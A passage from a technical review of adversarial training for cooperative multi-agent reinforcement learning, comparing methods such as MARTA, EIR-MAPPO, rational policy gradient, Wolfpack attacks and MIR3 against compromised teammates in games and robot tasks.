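| Number of members | One hostile robot out of three | 10 |
| Closeness to normal | The hostile robot must lift at least half the time | 5 |

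A takeover probability is the nearest equivalent of the force cap. It works much like the model in which an adversary sometimes takes over a lone agent's action, and it needs similar tuning. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that robustness grew slowly when attacks on the team's actions were too rare, and that learning suffered when they were too frequent.

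A per-step probability almost never produces a sustained attack. With a probability of 0.2, ten hostile steps in a row occur about once in ten million tries. EIR-MAPPO avoids this problem by choosing the attacker once per episode, and the episodes without an attacker preserve the learning signal.

MARTA limits takeovers by penalizing them. It trains a "Switcher", which decides at each step whether a team member malfunctions and which one, and an adversary that then chooses that member's action. The Switcher receives a penalty for every hostile step, so it learns to attack only where the damage exceeds the penalty. In the crate task every step is worth the same, so a penalty either changes nothing or stops all attacks. A penalty is more useful when some steps matter more than others. In Traffic Junction, where cars must cross a grid without colliding, the Switcher concentrated its attacks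 on the crossings and the points where cars enter and leave. Mguni and colleagues argue that an adversary that acts at every step makes a team too cautious. In a pursuit game, their learned timing also gave better results than random timing.

A variant of MARTA replaces the penalty for takeovers with a fixed number of them, and the Switcher keeps track of how many remain. Takeovers in MARTA are also short. Depending on the settings, each has a chance of between 0.5 and 0.95 of ending at every step, so the average length is at most two steps. But even a short takeover can do serious damage. If the robots must hold the crate up for all ten steps to earn anything, one hostile step is enough to reduce the reward to zero.

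In tests, MARTA did about as well as EIR-MAPPO when the same member kept malfunctioning, and better when the fault could move to any member at any step. The second test put EIR-MAPPO at a disadvantage because it is designed for a fault that stays with one member. Neither test involved a member that was hostile at every step. MARTA's convergence proof also favours the team, because its update lets the other members choose their joint action after the faulty member has chosen.

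The number of hostile members is only a rough guide to the damage. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how teammates learn to compensate for an attack on one member, for example by moving to guard it. An attack that then targets the helpers does far more harm. A bound in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) grows with the square of the number of compromised members but only linearly with the size of each disturbance.

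### Staying close to normal behaviour

Recent work on self-driving cars shows how to limit an attacker by its distance from normal behaviour. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy against another vehicle. Let $P_{\text{normal}}(y)$ be the probability that ordinary traffic makes manoeuvre y, and J(y) the driving policy's return when it meets y. The ideal attacker chooses y with probability

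$$P_{\text{attack}}(y)\;\propto\;P_{\text{normal}}(y)\,e^{-J(y)/\tau},$$

where the temperature τ sets how closely the attacker follows ordinary traffic. Suppose the other vehicle drives normally 90% of the time, cuts in 9.9% of the time and rams the car 0.1% of the time, and these leave the car with returns of 50, 40 and 0. With τ = 100, the attacker rams the car 0.2% of the time. With τ = 10 it does so 11% of the time, and with τ = 1 almost always.

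In the experiments, the attacker seemed to overwhelm the driver early in training when the temperature was near zero, while at a high temperature its attacks were little better than random traffic. With an intermediate temperature, the trained policies crashed in 24% of test runs, compared with 32% for policies trained only on recorded traffic. Both figures are averages over six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic, most of them adversarial.

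This limit suits the driving problem because a car on a public road mostly meets ordinary drivers. It's harder to justify for a compromised teammate, which needs to behave plausibly only to avoid detection. The formula also gives zero probability to anything that never happens in normal operation, so if a working robot always lifts, an attacker under this limit can never refuse to lift.

### An adversary with a reward for restraint

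Another option is to change what the adversary is rewarded for. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) tested this with a simulated car that had to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The adversary disturbed the steering and acceleration by up to 20% of the car's maximum. With a zero-sum reward, the adversary nearly always applied the largest disturbance it could. The driving policy became too cautious, failed to recover from early crashes or overfitted to constant maximum disturbances.

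Ma and colleagues therefore added 3 points per step to the adversary's reward for each of the two disturbances that stayed below its limit. They expected the adversary to start gently and push harder as the driver improved. They applied both rewards to RARL and to neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against its opponent's average past behaviour instead of its latest policy.

Ma and colleagues tested every policy in 500 runs. Against a newly trained adversary, the policy that combined fictitious self-play with the bonus had no failures and an average reward of about 400. Ordinary training without an adversary also began with no failures, but its results worsened quickly as the new adversary learned. RARL's rewards were similar to those of ordinary training. When they limited how fast the steering could turn, or changed the distance between the axles, many of the adversarially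 trained policies did worse than ordinary training. The combined method was safer than ordinary training in both tests, with slightly lower reward.

The study can serve as evidence against zero-sum training, but the clear gain required fictitious self-play as well as the bonus. The size of the bonus also matters. The car can earn at most 3.5 points per step, so an adversary that collects both bonuses makes at least 2.5 points for every step of the run. A crash gives the adversary 5 points once and ends the run. Unless the run is almost over, this adversary does better by keeping the car on the road, much as RACER's adversary does by keeping a walker on its feet.

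### Self-sabotage in a cooperative game

A bonus for small disturbances doesn't help when the most damaging action is simply to stop cooperating. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, study this problem in games where both players would normally want the same outcome. In Lauffer and colleagues' first example, the two players share these rewards:

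| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary trained to minimise the victim's reward always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whichever action it takes, so it has no reason to prefer one, as in the crate task with two robots. The adversary gets −1 too. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, meaning behaviour that goes against an agent's own incentives in the underlying game.

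Their remedy is to require that the adversary's policy be a best response to at least one policy its partner might have. If $O_i$ is the objective of agent i in training, such as minimising the victim's reward, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi_i}\;O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_i\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i})\ \text{for some}\ \pi'_{-i}.$$

BR is the set of best responses under agent i's ordinary reward, and $\pi'_{-i}$ is a possible policy for the other players, which may differ from the one they actually use.

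In the example, suppose a partner plays A with probability q. C earns q, D earns 1 − q and E earns −1. C is the best response when q is above one half, D is best when q is below one half, and E is never best, so the constraint rules out E. If the victim always plays A, the adversary can still hurt it by playing D, which is the best response to a partner that plays B. The victim's best policy is to play A and B with equal probability, which guarantees 0.5 against every adversary the constraint allows.

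The constraint has no effect in a zero-sum game, because the adversary's ordinary reward is the negative of the victim's. The reply that harms the victim most is therefore also a best response. Against "always rock" in rock-paper-scissors, for instance, paper is both. RARL's game is zero-sum, so its adversary would satisfy the constraint without any change to the algorithm.

### Training through a manipulator

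Checking directly whether a policy is a best response to some partner would be difficult. Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, rational policy gradient (RPG), instead adds a manipulator, which takes the victim's place in a separate copy of the game. The adversary trains only to earn a high shared reward with the manipulator. The manipulator has the hostile objective of playing so that the habits the adversary learns will hurt the real victim.

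Let θ be the adversary's parameters, $\theta^M$ the manipulator's, U the reward the adversary earns with the manipulator, and O the hostile objective. The manipulator first works out how the adversary would learn, then adjusts its own play:

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}U(\theta,\theta^M),\qquad \theta^M\leftarrow\theta^M+\beta\,\nabla_{\theta^M}O(\theta').$$

The second gradient passes through θ′, so it measures how a change in the manipulator's play would alter what the adversary learns.

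In the matrix game without E, suppose the victim plays A with probability 0.9. The manipulator plays A with probability m, and the adversary plays D with probability d. Both m and d start at 0.5, with α = 0.1 and β = 1.

1. With the manipulator, the adversary earns m(1 − d) + (1 − m)d. The slope in d is 1 − 2m, so a trial step would move d to d′ = d + 0.1(1 − 2m).
2. With the real victim, the updated adversary would produce a reward of 0.9(1 − d′) + 0.1d′ = 0.9 − 0.8d′.
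3. The manipulator wants to lower this reward, so it wants d′ to rise. Its gradient step reduces m from 0.5 to 0.34.
4. The adversary now takes a real step. Its partner plays B more often than A, so it raises d from 0.5 to 0.532.

The victim's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.474. If the victim is also learning, it now gains by playing B more often. The adversary never has a reason to learn E, because E earns −1 with every manipulator.

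The full algorithm can look several trial steps ahead, which helped training in the matrix game settle on the even mix of A and B. The adversary also does a small share of its training with its real partner, typically weighted at 0.05 to 0.2. Without this, the manipulator could succeed just by making that partner unfamiliar to the adversary, but if the share is too large, the manipulator loses its influence. Lauffer and colleagues discard the manipulators after training.

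The method is not guaranteed to reach policies that satisfy the constraint. Its gradients are noisy, so it needs large batches of data, and in one application the manipulators made training about three times slower.

### What rational attacks found

Lauffer and colleagues applied RPG to several existing methods. Adversarial training trains a victim and an adversary together. PAIRED rewards the adversary for regret, which is how much more reward a second partner earns with the adversary than the victim does. Adversarial diversity trains policies to score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other. Self-play, the baseline, has no adversary.

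One test used a version of STORM, a grid game in which two agents collect red or green coins and earn 1 if they meet and show the same colour. Neither agent could see the other's position. The researchers froze each trained victim and attacked it in three ways:

| Victim's training | Reward in training | Unconstrained attack | Rational attack on reward | Rational attack on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
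| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED with RPG | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The unconstrained attacker collected no coins, so every victim scored zero and the test couldn't distinguish good policies from bad ones. The regret attack was more informative because it reduced the self-play policy's score from 0.98 to 0.16 but left PAIRED with RPG at 0.84.

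The rational attack on reward was unreliable. It directly minimised the victim's reward under the same constraint as the rational attack on regret, so a perfect search would have done at least as much damage. Instead, it did less, leaving the self-play policy at 0.96. A high score against the reward attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup, a self-play policy scored 240 with its usual partner in a small kitchen. On Lauffer and colleagues' project page, an unconstrained attacker stands in front of the plate dispenser. The rational attacker instead exploited the victim's expectation that both cooks would move around each other clockwise. It moved anticlockwise and got in the victim's way, and the score fell to 4.6.

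Results from the same kitchen show how self-sabotage can look like diversity. Adversarial diversity produced two policies that scored 240 with their own copies but only 1.25 with each other. Policies from CoMeDi, an earlier method meant to prevent sabotage, scored 220 with their own copies and 2 with each other. Under both methods, the agents blocked the plate dispenser when they met an unfamiliar partner. RPG's policies scored 240 in both pairings, which suggests that this kitchen has little room for truly incompatible strategies.

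Lauffer and colleagues also paired policies from different training runs and methods. In Overcooked, policies trained with adversarial diversity using RPG worked with a wider range of partners than self-play policies, including in two larger kitchens where several strategies are possible. In simplified versions of the card game Hanabi, the advantage was less clear because self-play with extra randomness also did well.

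### Unfamiliar partners and compromised ones

The constraint suits the problem of working with a competent stranger. A cook who moves anticlockwise wants to serve soup and would do well with a partner who also moves that way. Training against such cooks prepares a policy for unfamiliar habits. It doesn't cover every well-meaning partner, because a beginner may play so clumsily that their policy isn't the best response to any partner's.

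A compromised teammate is different because it does not benefit from the shared reward. If it aims to minimise that reward, the game between it and the team is zero-sum, and blocking the plate dispenser is rational. The constraint excludes this attack only because it applies the replaced teammate's reward to the attacker.

Another of Lauffer and colleagues' matrix games shows what this exclusion can cost:

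| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

E is now the best response to every partner, so a rational adversary always plays it. The victim earns 1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing about choosing between A and B. It may end up always playing A, and a compromised partner can then reduce the reward to zero by playing D. An even mix of A and B would have guaranteed 0.45. The constraint here removes attacks that the victim could have learned to withstand, whereas in the first matrix game it removed an attack against which the victim had no defence.

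The constraint can also permit sabotage. In the two-robot crate task without an energy cost, if the partner never lifts, the reward is zero whether or not the adversary lifts, so refusing to lift is a best response. An adversary that always refuses therefore meets the formal definition of rational. RPG does a small share of its training with the real partner, which removes this loophole if that partner sometimes lifts, because the adversary then earns more by lifting too.

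Estimating the security value of a team that may contain a compromised member therefore requires an attacker that is free to sabotage the task, so a high score against rational attackers is not such an estimate. The task must also leave the team enough spare members that good and bad policies produce different results.

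## Which experimental lessons hold in cooperative teams

Single-agent experiments suggest four rules of thumb for training with an adversary:

1. A learned adversary trains a better policy than a fixed or random one.
2. Several adversaries work better than one.
3. Training under attack doesn't reduce performance when nobody attacks, and may even raise it.
4. Robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to others, as when a robot that trained against pushes also copes with changed friction.

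Team experiments support each rule only in part, and sometimes contradict it.

### Learned, fixed and random adversaries

The clearest support for learned adversaries comes from *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026), in which six agents share a resource for 100 steps. At each step, every agent either claims the one available unit or leaves it to the others. A lone claimer takes the whole unit. If several agents claim it, a fraction c is wasted and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has collected the least so far. The cooperators share one policy, whose objective is a high and even income among them, while a defector's objective is to maximize its own income.

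Cooperators can reduce a defector's payoff by contesting its claim. With c = 0.5, a defector that claims alone gets 1 and the others get nothing. If one cooperator also claims, each of the two gets 0.25 and half the unit is lost, so the cooperators should contest only when a defector is present. They don't know how many defectors there are and have to infer the number from how often each agent has claimed.

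Savcı trained some cooperators against a fixed defector that always claims, and others against a league, which is a growing pool of learned defectors. Each new member of the league learns to exploit the cooperators' latest policy. To test a policy, Savcı froze it and trained a new defector against it. The free-ride score is the defector's share of everything the agents collected, divided by its fair share of one sixth. A score of 1 is fair, and 6 means the defector took everything.

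| Waste c | Fixed defector in training, new defector in test | League in training, new defector in test | League in training, always-claiming defector in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

Against a newly trained defector, the league policies did much better at every level of waste. Their cooperators also trained for longer, with 7,200 updates instead of 3,000. The extra training probably doesn't explain the gap, because a variant with four learned defectors scored about as well as the league after 3,000 updates, at least at the two lower levels of waste.

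The results in the last column are less encouraging. When a league policy punished claims, the new defector learned to hold back for three quarters of the episode and claim mostly near the end, when little time remained for punishment. A defector that always claims does not respond to punishment, and at c = 0.9 it took almost four times its fair share. Contested claims waste most of the resource, so it may still have collected less in total than the defector that held back. Punishment deters a selfish defector because of this loss.

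We can infer little about compromised members from these results, because a hostile teammate would welcome the waste. Selfish defectors also gain less in groups than alone, because each has less to exploit, whereas more saboteurs could do more damage. When Savcı trained cooperators for up to four defectors, a lone defector scored between 1.13 and 1.60, while groups of two or three scored at most 1.11.

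StarCraft experiments with hostile actions give a different ranking. Lee, Hwang and colleagues, in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, started from the same kind of QMIX policy on six maps and trained it further under different attacks. Their own attack has three parts:

1. A planning network predicts when an attack would most reduce the team's estimated value, and the attack is likeliest to start then.
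2. The attacker picks a team member at random and replaces its action with the one that the team's value function rates lowest.
3. For the next three steps, the attacker does the same to the members whose preferred actions would change most in response to the first attack.

The attacker sees the planned joint action before it replaces any part, so it is an insider. A battle contains one or two such attacks. WALL is the name for QMIX with this attack in training. The table gives average win rates in per cent, over five seeds per map:

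| Attack in training | No attack in test | Random actions | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (QMIX) | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random actions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| One learned attacker (RARL) | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| Population of attackers (RAP) | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| Evolved attackers (ROMANCE) | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Small disturbances (ERNIE) | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
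| Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Random attacks trained a better team than RARL's learned attacker in three of the four tests. Under the Wolfpack attack, the group trained with random attacks won more often on five of the six maps. Pinto and colleagues had rejected random disturbances for robots because harmful pushes are rare in a large space of forces. A marine on the smallest map has only nine possible actions, and three of them are shots at a particular enemy, so replacing its chosen action with a random one often wastes a shot. Random attacks are therefore a stronger baseline in such games than in robot control.

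Deliberately chosen attacks can still be worth the effort. Lee and colleagues trained a version of WALL that chose the follow-up targets and timing at random, with the same number of attacks. It was less robust than the full version on both maps tested. But they tested both versions against the full Wolfpack attack, which favored the full version because it had trained against that attack.

### Training without an adversary

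Another approach removes the adversary from training altogether. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) introduces MIR3, which discourages team members from reacting too strongly to what they see. At each step the team receives

$$r-\lambda\,I(h;a),$$

where r is the ordinary reward, h is what the members have observed and done so far, a is their joint action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The mutual information I(h; a) measures how much the history reveals about the action. If a robot turns left or right according to one of two equally likely signals, its history determines its action and the mutual information is one bit. If it always turns left, or tosses a coin, the mutual information is zero.

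The idea is that a hostile member influences its teammates mainly through what they observe, so it can't mislead them as easily if they rely less on their observations. The paper proves that the penalised reward is a lower bound on a combination of normal and worst-case performance. The proof assumes that every history is equally likely when averaged over all possible attacks, and the paper acknowledges that this may be false and that the bound may be loose.

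The MIR3 paper tested each policy by freezing it and training a new attacker against every team member in turn. On six StarCraft tasks, MIR3 withstood these attacks better than four methods that prepare for adversaries during training, including M3DDPG and ERNIE, whether the underlying algorithm was QMIX or MADDPG. The paper also transferred policies from simulation to ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in a two-metre square arena while an attacker controlled one of them. MIR3's average reward there was 14.29% higher than that of the best alternative.

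The older methods had done well against the attackers they trained with, which suggests that those attackers were too weak. A team of ten has ten possible attackers, and 45 possible pairs if two members may be hostile. Training has to find a strong attack for each case, whereas RARL has to find only one. This difficulty may explain MIR3's advantage better than any general weakness of adversarial training. The researchers expect methods with explicit adversaries to do better when only a few kinds of attack are possible.

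MIR3 trains agents to depend less on their teammates, while EIR-MAPPO trains them to watch their teammates' behaviour more closely to identify the hostile one. EIR-MAPPO was not among the four baselines, so it remains unclear which approach works better.

### One attacker or a variety

On Hopper, a population of adversaries had clearly worked better than a single one. Savcı compared three ways of supplying learned defectors: one that trains alongside the cooperators, four that take turns, and the league. At c = 0.3, all three averaged a free-ride score of about 1.48. At c = 0.5, the averages were between 1.18 and 1.46, and their error ranges overlapped.

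This comparison used five seeds and only the two lower levels of waste, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. In the larger set of runs, the league's average at c = 0.3 was 1.33 instead of 1.48, so chance alone can move a score by as much as 0.15. Savcı also says that training with a single defector is sensitive to the seed at low levels of waste, and the averages don't show this.

The game allows little variety in attacks. A defector chooses only when to claim, and every training scheme already varied the number of defectors from episode to episode. In a walking task, by contrast, pushes from the north and the south require different defences.

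The StarCraft results lean towards training against varied attackers. RAP, the population method of Vinitsky and colleagues applied to teams, had a higher win rate than RARL in all four tests, by 2 to 8 percentage points, though most of these differences are smaller than the spread between seeds. ROMANCE evolves a set of attackers that differ from one another. It beat RAP by 6 points against evolved attackers of this kind, but by only 0.6 points under the Wolfpack attack, which targets several team members in a coordinated way. None of ROMANCE's own attackers did this. A population therefore helps mainly against attacks similar to those it contains.

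In a team, an attacker can also vary which member it strikes, which it can't do against a single robot. Lee and colleagues found that training against the Wolfpack attack produced less robust policies when the attack always started with the member whose loss would hurt most than when the first target was random. Starting with that member sometimes did more damage to an undefended team, but it gave the defenders a narrower range of situations to learn from.

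Attacks with some randomness in their timing also trained stronger policies than attacks that always came at the most damaging moments or attacks spread almost evenly over the battle. With eight marines, three follow-up targets gave the best results, while four disrupted learning. These experiments support varying the victim and the timing, which a designer can do with a single attacker. The case for maintaining several attacker networks is weaker, although BATPAL, Kazari and Dán's method of training against several levels of severity, also did well.

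### Performance when nobody attacks

In the 2017 robot experiments, adversarial training raised the best returns measured without disturbances on some tasks, including HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and lowered them slightly on Swimmer and Hopper. Team results are also mixed. In the StarCraft comparison, when there was no attack, plain QMIX won 98.7% of battles. WALL won slightly more (99.4%), while RAP (94.7%) and RARL (92.5%) won fewer.

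Plain QMIX wins almost every battle on these maps, so the test can show harm but hardly any benefit. The harm seems to come from a few failed runs. On the map with nine units, RARL's win rate averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 33.7 points, and four runs at 99% and one at 24% would give about the same figures. The loss in ordinary performance may therefore be small for someone who can train several teams and discard the failures, but the risk is larger for someone who can train only one.

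Savcı found effects in both directions within one game. Three earlier methods for training fair teams, GGF, FEN and SOTO, normally train without defectors. Savcı put each through the same league training as the new method. The table shows the fraction of the resource that reached the agents when no defector was present, averaged over the four levels of waste:

| Method | Original training | League training |
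|---|---|---|
| GGF | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| FEN | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| SOTO | 0.40 | 0.96 |

Under league training, FEN's cooperators mostly learned to claim at every step, which protects them from a defector but wastes the resource even when everyone cooperates. SOTO's cooperators, which had claimed at every step under their original training, learned to take turns but became easier to exploit. A defector's free-ride score against them rose from 1.0 to between 1.55 and 4.26, depending on the level of waste. The league also changed the length and schedule of training, so the adversaries may not be the only cause.

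Savcı's own cooperators delivered 97% to 100% of the resource when no defector was present. Their objective rewards both a high average income and a small spread, and a third of their training episodes contained no defector. They also used a different kind of network from the three older methods, so the comparison doesn't show which of these features matters. When no attacker was present, EIR-MAPPO also performed about as well as an unprotected team, and half of its training episodes had no hostile member. Regular training without an attacker plausibly protects performance when none is present, although neither study varied the proportion of such episodes.

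The strength of the protection also matters. In the MIR3 experiments, a small penalty on mutual information left ordinary StarCraft performance unchanged or slightly better. When the penalty's weight, λ, exceeded 0.0005, team members could no longer use their observations, and performance collapsed both with and without an attacker.

### From one disturbance to another

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is the largest study of whether robustness transfers in teams. Li, Mao and colleagues trained teams with three standard algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, and then disturbed the trained policies. The 18 tasks involve pairs of robotic hands, swarms of small drones, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. Combining 34 training variants, 18 tasks, five seeds and 27 test conditions gave 82,620 experiments, which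 took about 230,000 GPU hours.

The experiments used 13 disturbances. Six affect observations through random noise, an attack that does the most harm at each step, or a learned attack, each applied either strongly to one team member or weakly to all. Six more do the same to actions. The last changes the environment, for instance by adding larger obstacles. Each disturbance gives two scores. Robustness is the return while the disturbance lasts, and resilience is the return after it ends, starting from the state in which it left the team. Including a test with no disturbance, there are 27 conditions.

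A policy that did well under one disturbance of observations tended to do well under others, but this predicted its score under disturbed actions or a changed environment much less reliably. Scores under attacks on one member were also a weaker predictor of scores under attacks on all members. The type of disturbance mattered for the algorithms too, with MADDPG coping better with disturbed actions and the other two with disturbed observations. Li, Mao and colleagues suggest that MADDPG benefits from the random noise it adds to its actions throughout training.

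They conclude that robustness doesn't generalise across types of disturbance or from one member to all. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion in three ways:

- They describe the different types as uncorrelated, but their statistical test compares the sizes of the correlations. It can show that correlations between types are lower than those within a type, not that they are zero.
- The test of types has 156 data points, twice the number of pairs that 13 disturbances can form, so it seems to count every pair twice. That makes a result look more certain than it is. This matters most for the comparison of one member with all members, which has a similar problem and was only moderately significant to begin with.
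- No policy trained under any of the disturbances. The study shows that ordinary policies which happen to resist one disturbance may not resist another. It doesn't test whether training against one disturbance protects against another.

General skill may also make robustness look more transferable than it is. Teams that cooperated well without a disturbance usually coped well with mild ones, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Different mild tests could therefore rank policies in the same order because some policies are better at the task.

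Experiments that did include training under attack suggest that learning to resist hostile actions helps with disturbed observations more than the reverse. In its original tests, EIR-MAPPO, which trains against hostile actions, also coped with noise in one member's observations, whereas RMAAC's training on disturbed observations didn't protect it against hostile actions. Li, Mao and colleagues, however, cite EIR-MAPPO as a method that resists hostile actions but not disturbed observations. Training against one member's wrong actions may help less if every member is misled at once, because no reliable teammates remain to compensate.

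The same asymmetry appears among attacks on actions. WALL had trained only on the Wolfpack attack, but it beat the team trained on random attacks when both faced random attacks, and it beat ROMANCE when both faced evolved attackers. ROMANCE's win rate fell from 87.5% against the kind of attackers it had trained against to 59.1% under the Wolfpack attack. Training against a strong, coordinated attack prepared teams for weaker attacks of the same type, but the reverse was not true.

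Robustness may also fail to carry over to a larger team. Savcı applied policies trained with six agents to a team of 24 that contained one defector. The free-ride score was 1.85 at c = 0.3 but 8.8 at c = 0.9. One agent's behaviour is harder to notice in a larger team, so the cooperators reacted later. When contested claims waste most of the resource, even a short delay can give the defector a large share. If it claims five units before anyone reacts, and every later step delivers only 0.1 units, it has already taken more than a third of the total, which is over eight times its fair share in a team of 24. When the number of defectors grew in proportion to the team, the policies transferred well, even to 48 agents.

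### Tuning and the strength of the test

Algorithms are hard to compare when tuning affects the results more than the choice of algorithm does. Li, Mao and colleagues found that in 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting mattered more than changing the algorithm. On the most sensitive tasks, one such change altered ordinary performance by up to 190% and robustness by up to 1,123%.

On average, choosing the best settings for each task raised ordinary performance by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they reported. However, the settings also helped ERNIE, a method that wasn't used to choose them, raising its robustness by 66% and its ordinary performance by 89%. A robust method with default settings may therefore lose to a rival mainly because nobody tuned it.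 In the Wolfpack comparison, Lee and colleagues tuned their own attack but used the published settings for the other methods.

Good settings also differ between benchmarks, including whether team members should share one neural network or each have their own. On a StarCraft map with three marines, MAPPO's return was 18.6 with a shared network and 11.6 with separate ones. On a simulated four-legged robot, it was 12,256 with a shared network and 17,261 with separate ones. Much of the evidence on hostile teammates comes from StarCraft, so a ranking found there may not hold for robots with specialised parts.

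The attacks themselves differ even more:

| Study | Who is hostile or disturbed | For how long | How the researchers chose the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savcı | Usually one selfish member | Whole episode | New defector against each policy, plus a fixed script |
| Lee and colleagues | Several members in turn | Usually four or eight steps | Fixed procedure based on estimated values |
| MIR3 | One or two members | Whole episode | New attacker against each policy |
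| Li, Mao and colleagues | One member or all | Whole episode, often at partial strength | Noise, one-step attacks and learned attacks |

An attack's strength can be unclear even within one study. In the main text, Li, Mao and colleagues give a probability of 0.2 for replacing a single member's action, which makes the attack an occasional disturbance. In the appendix, they give a probability of 1 for the learned version of that attack, which means a complete takeover of that member's actions.

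On the StarCraft map with three marines on each side, WALL won 90.8% of its battles under the Wolfpack attack, which lasted four steps. In the MIR3 experiments, StarCraft tasks became unsolvable when an attacker controlled one member for the whole battle, so the team received an extra marine. A team can therefore win most battles against a brief attack and still be certain to lose when a teammate is compromised throughout.
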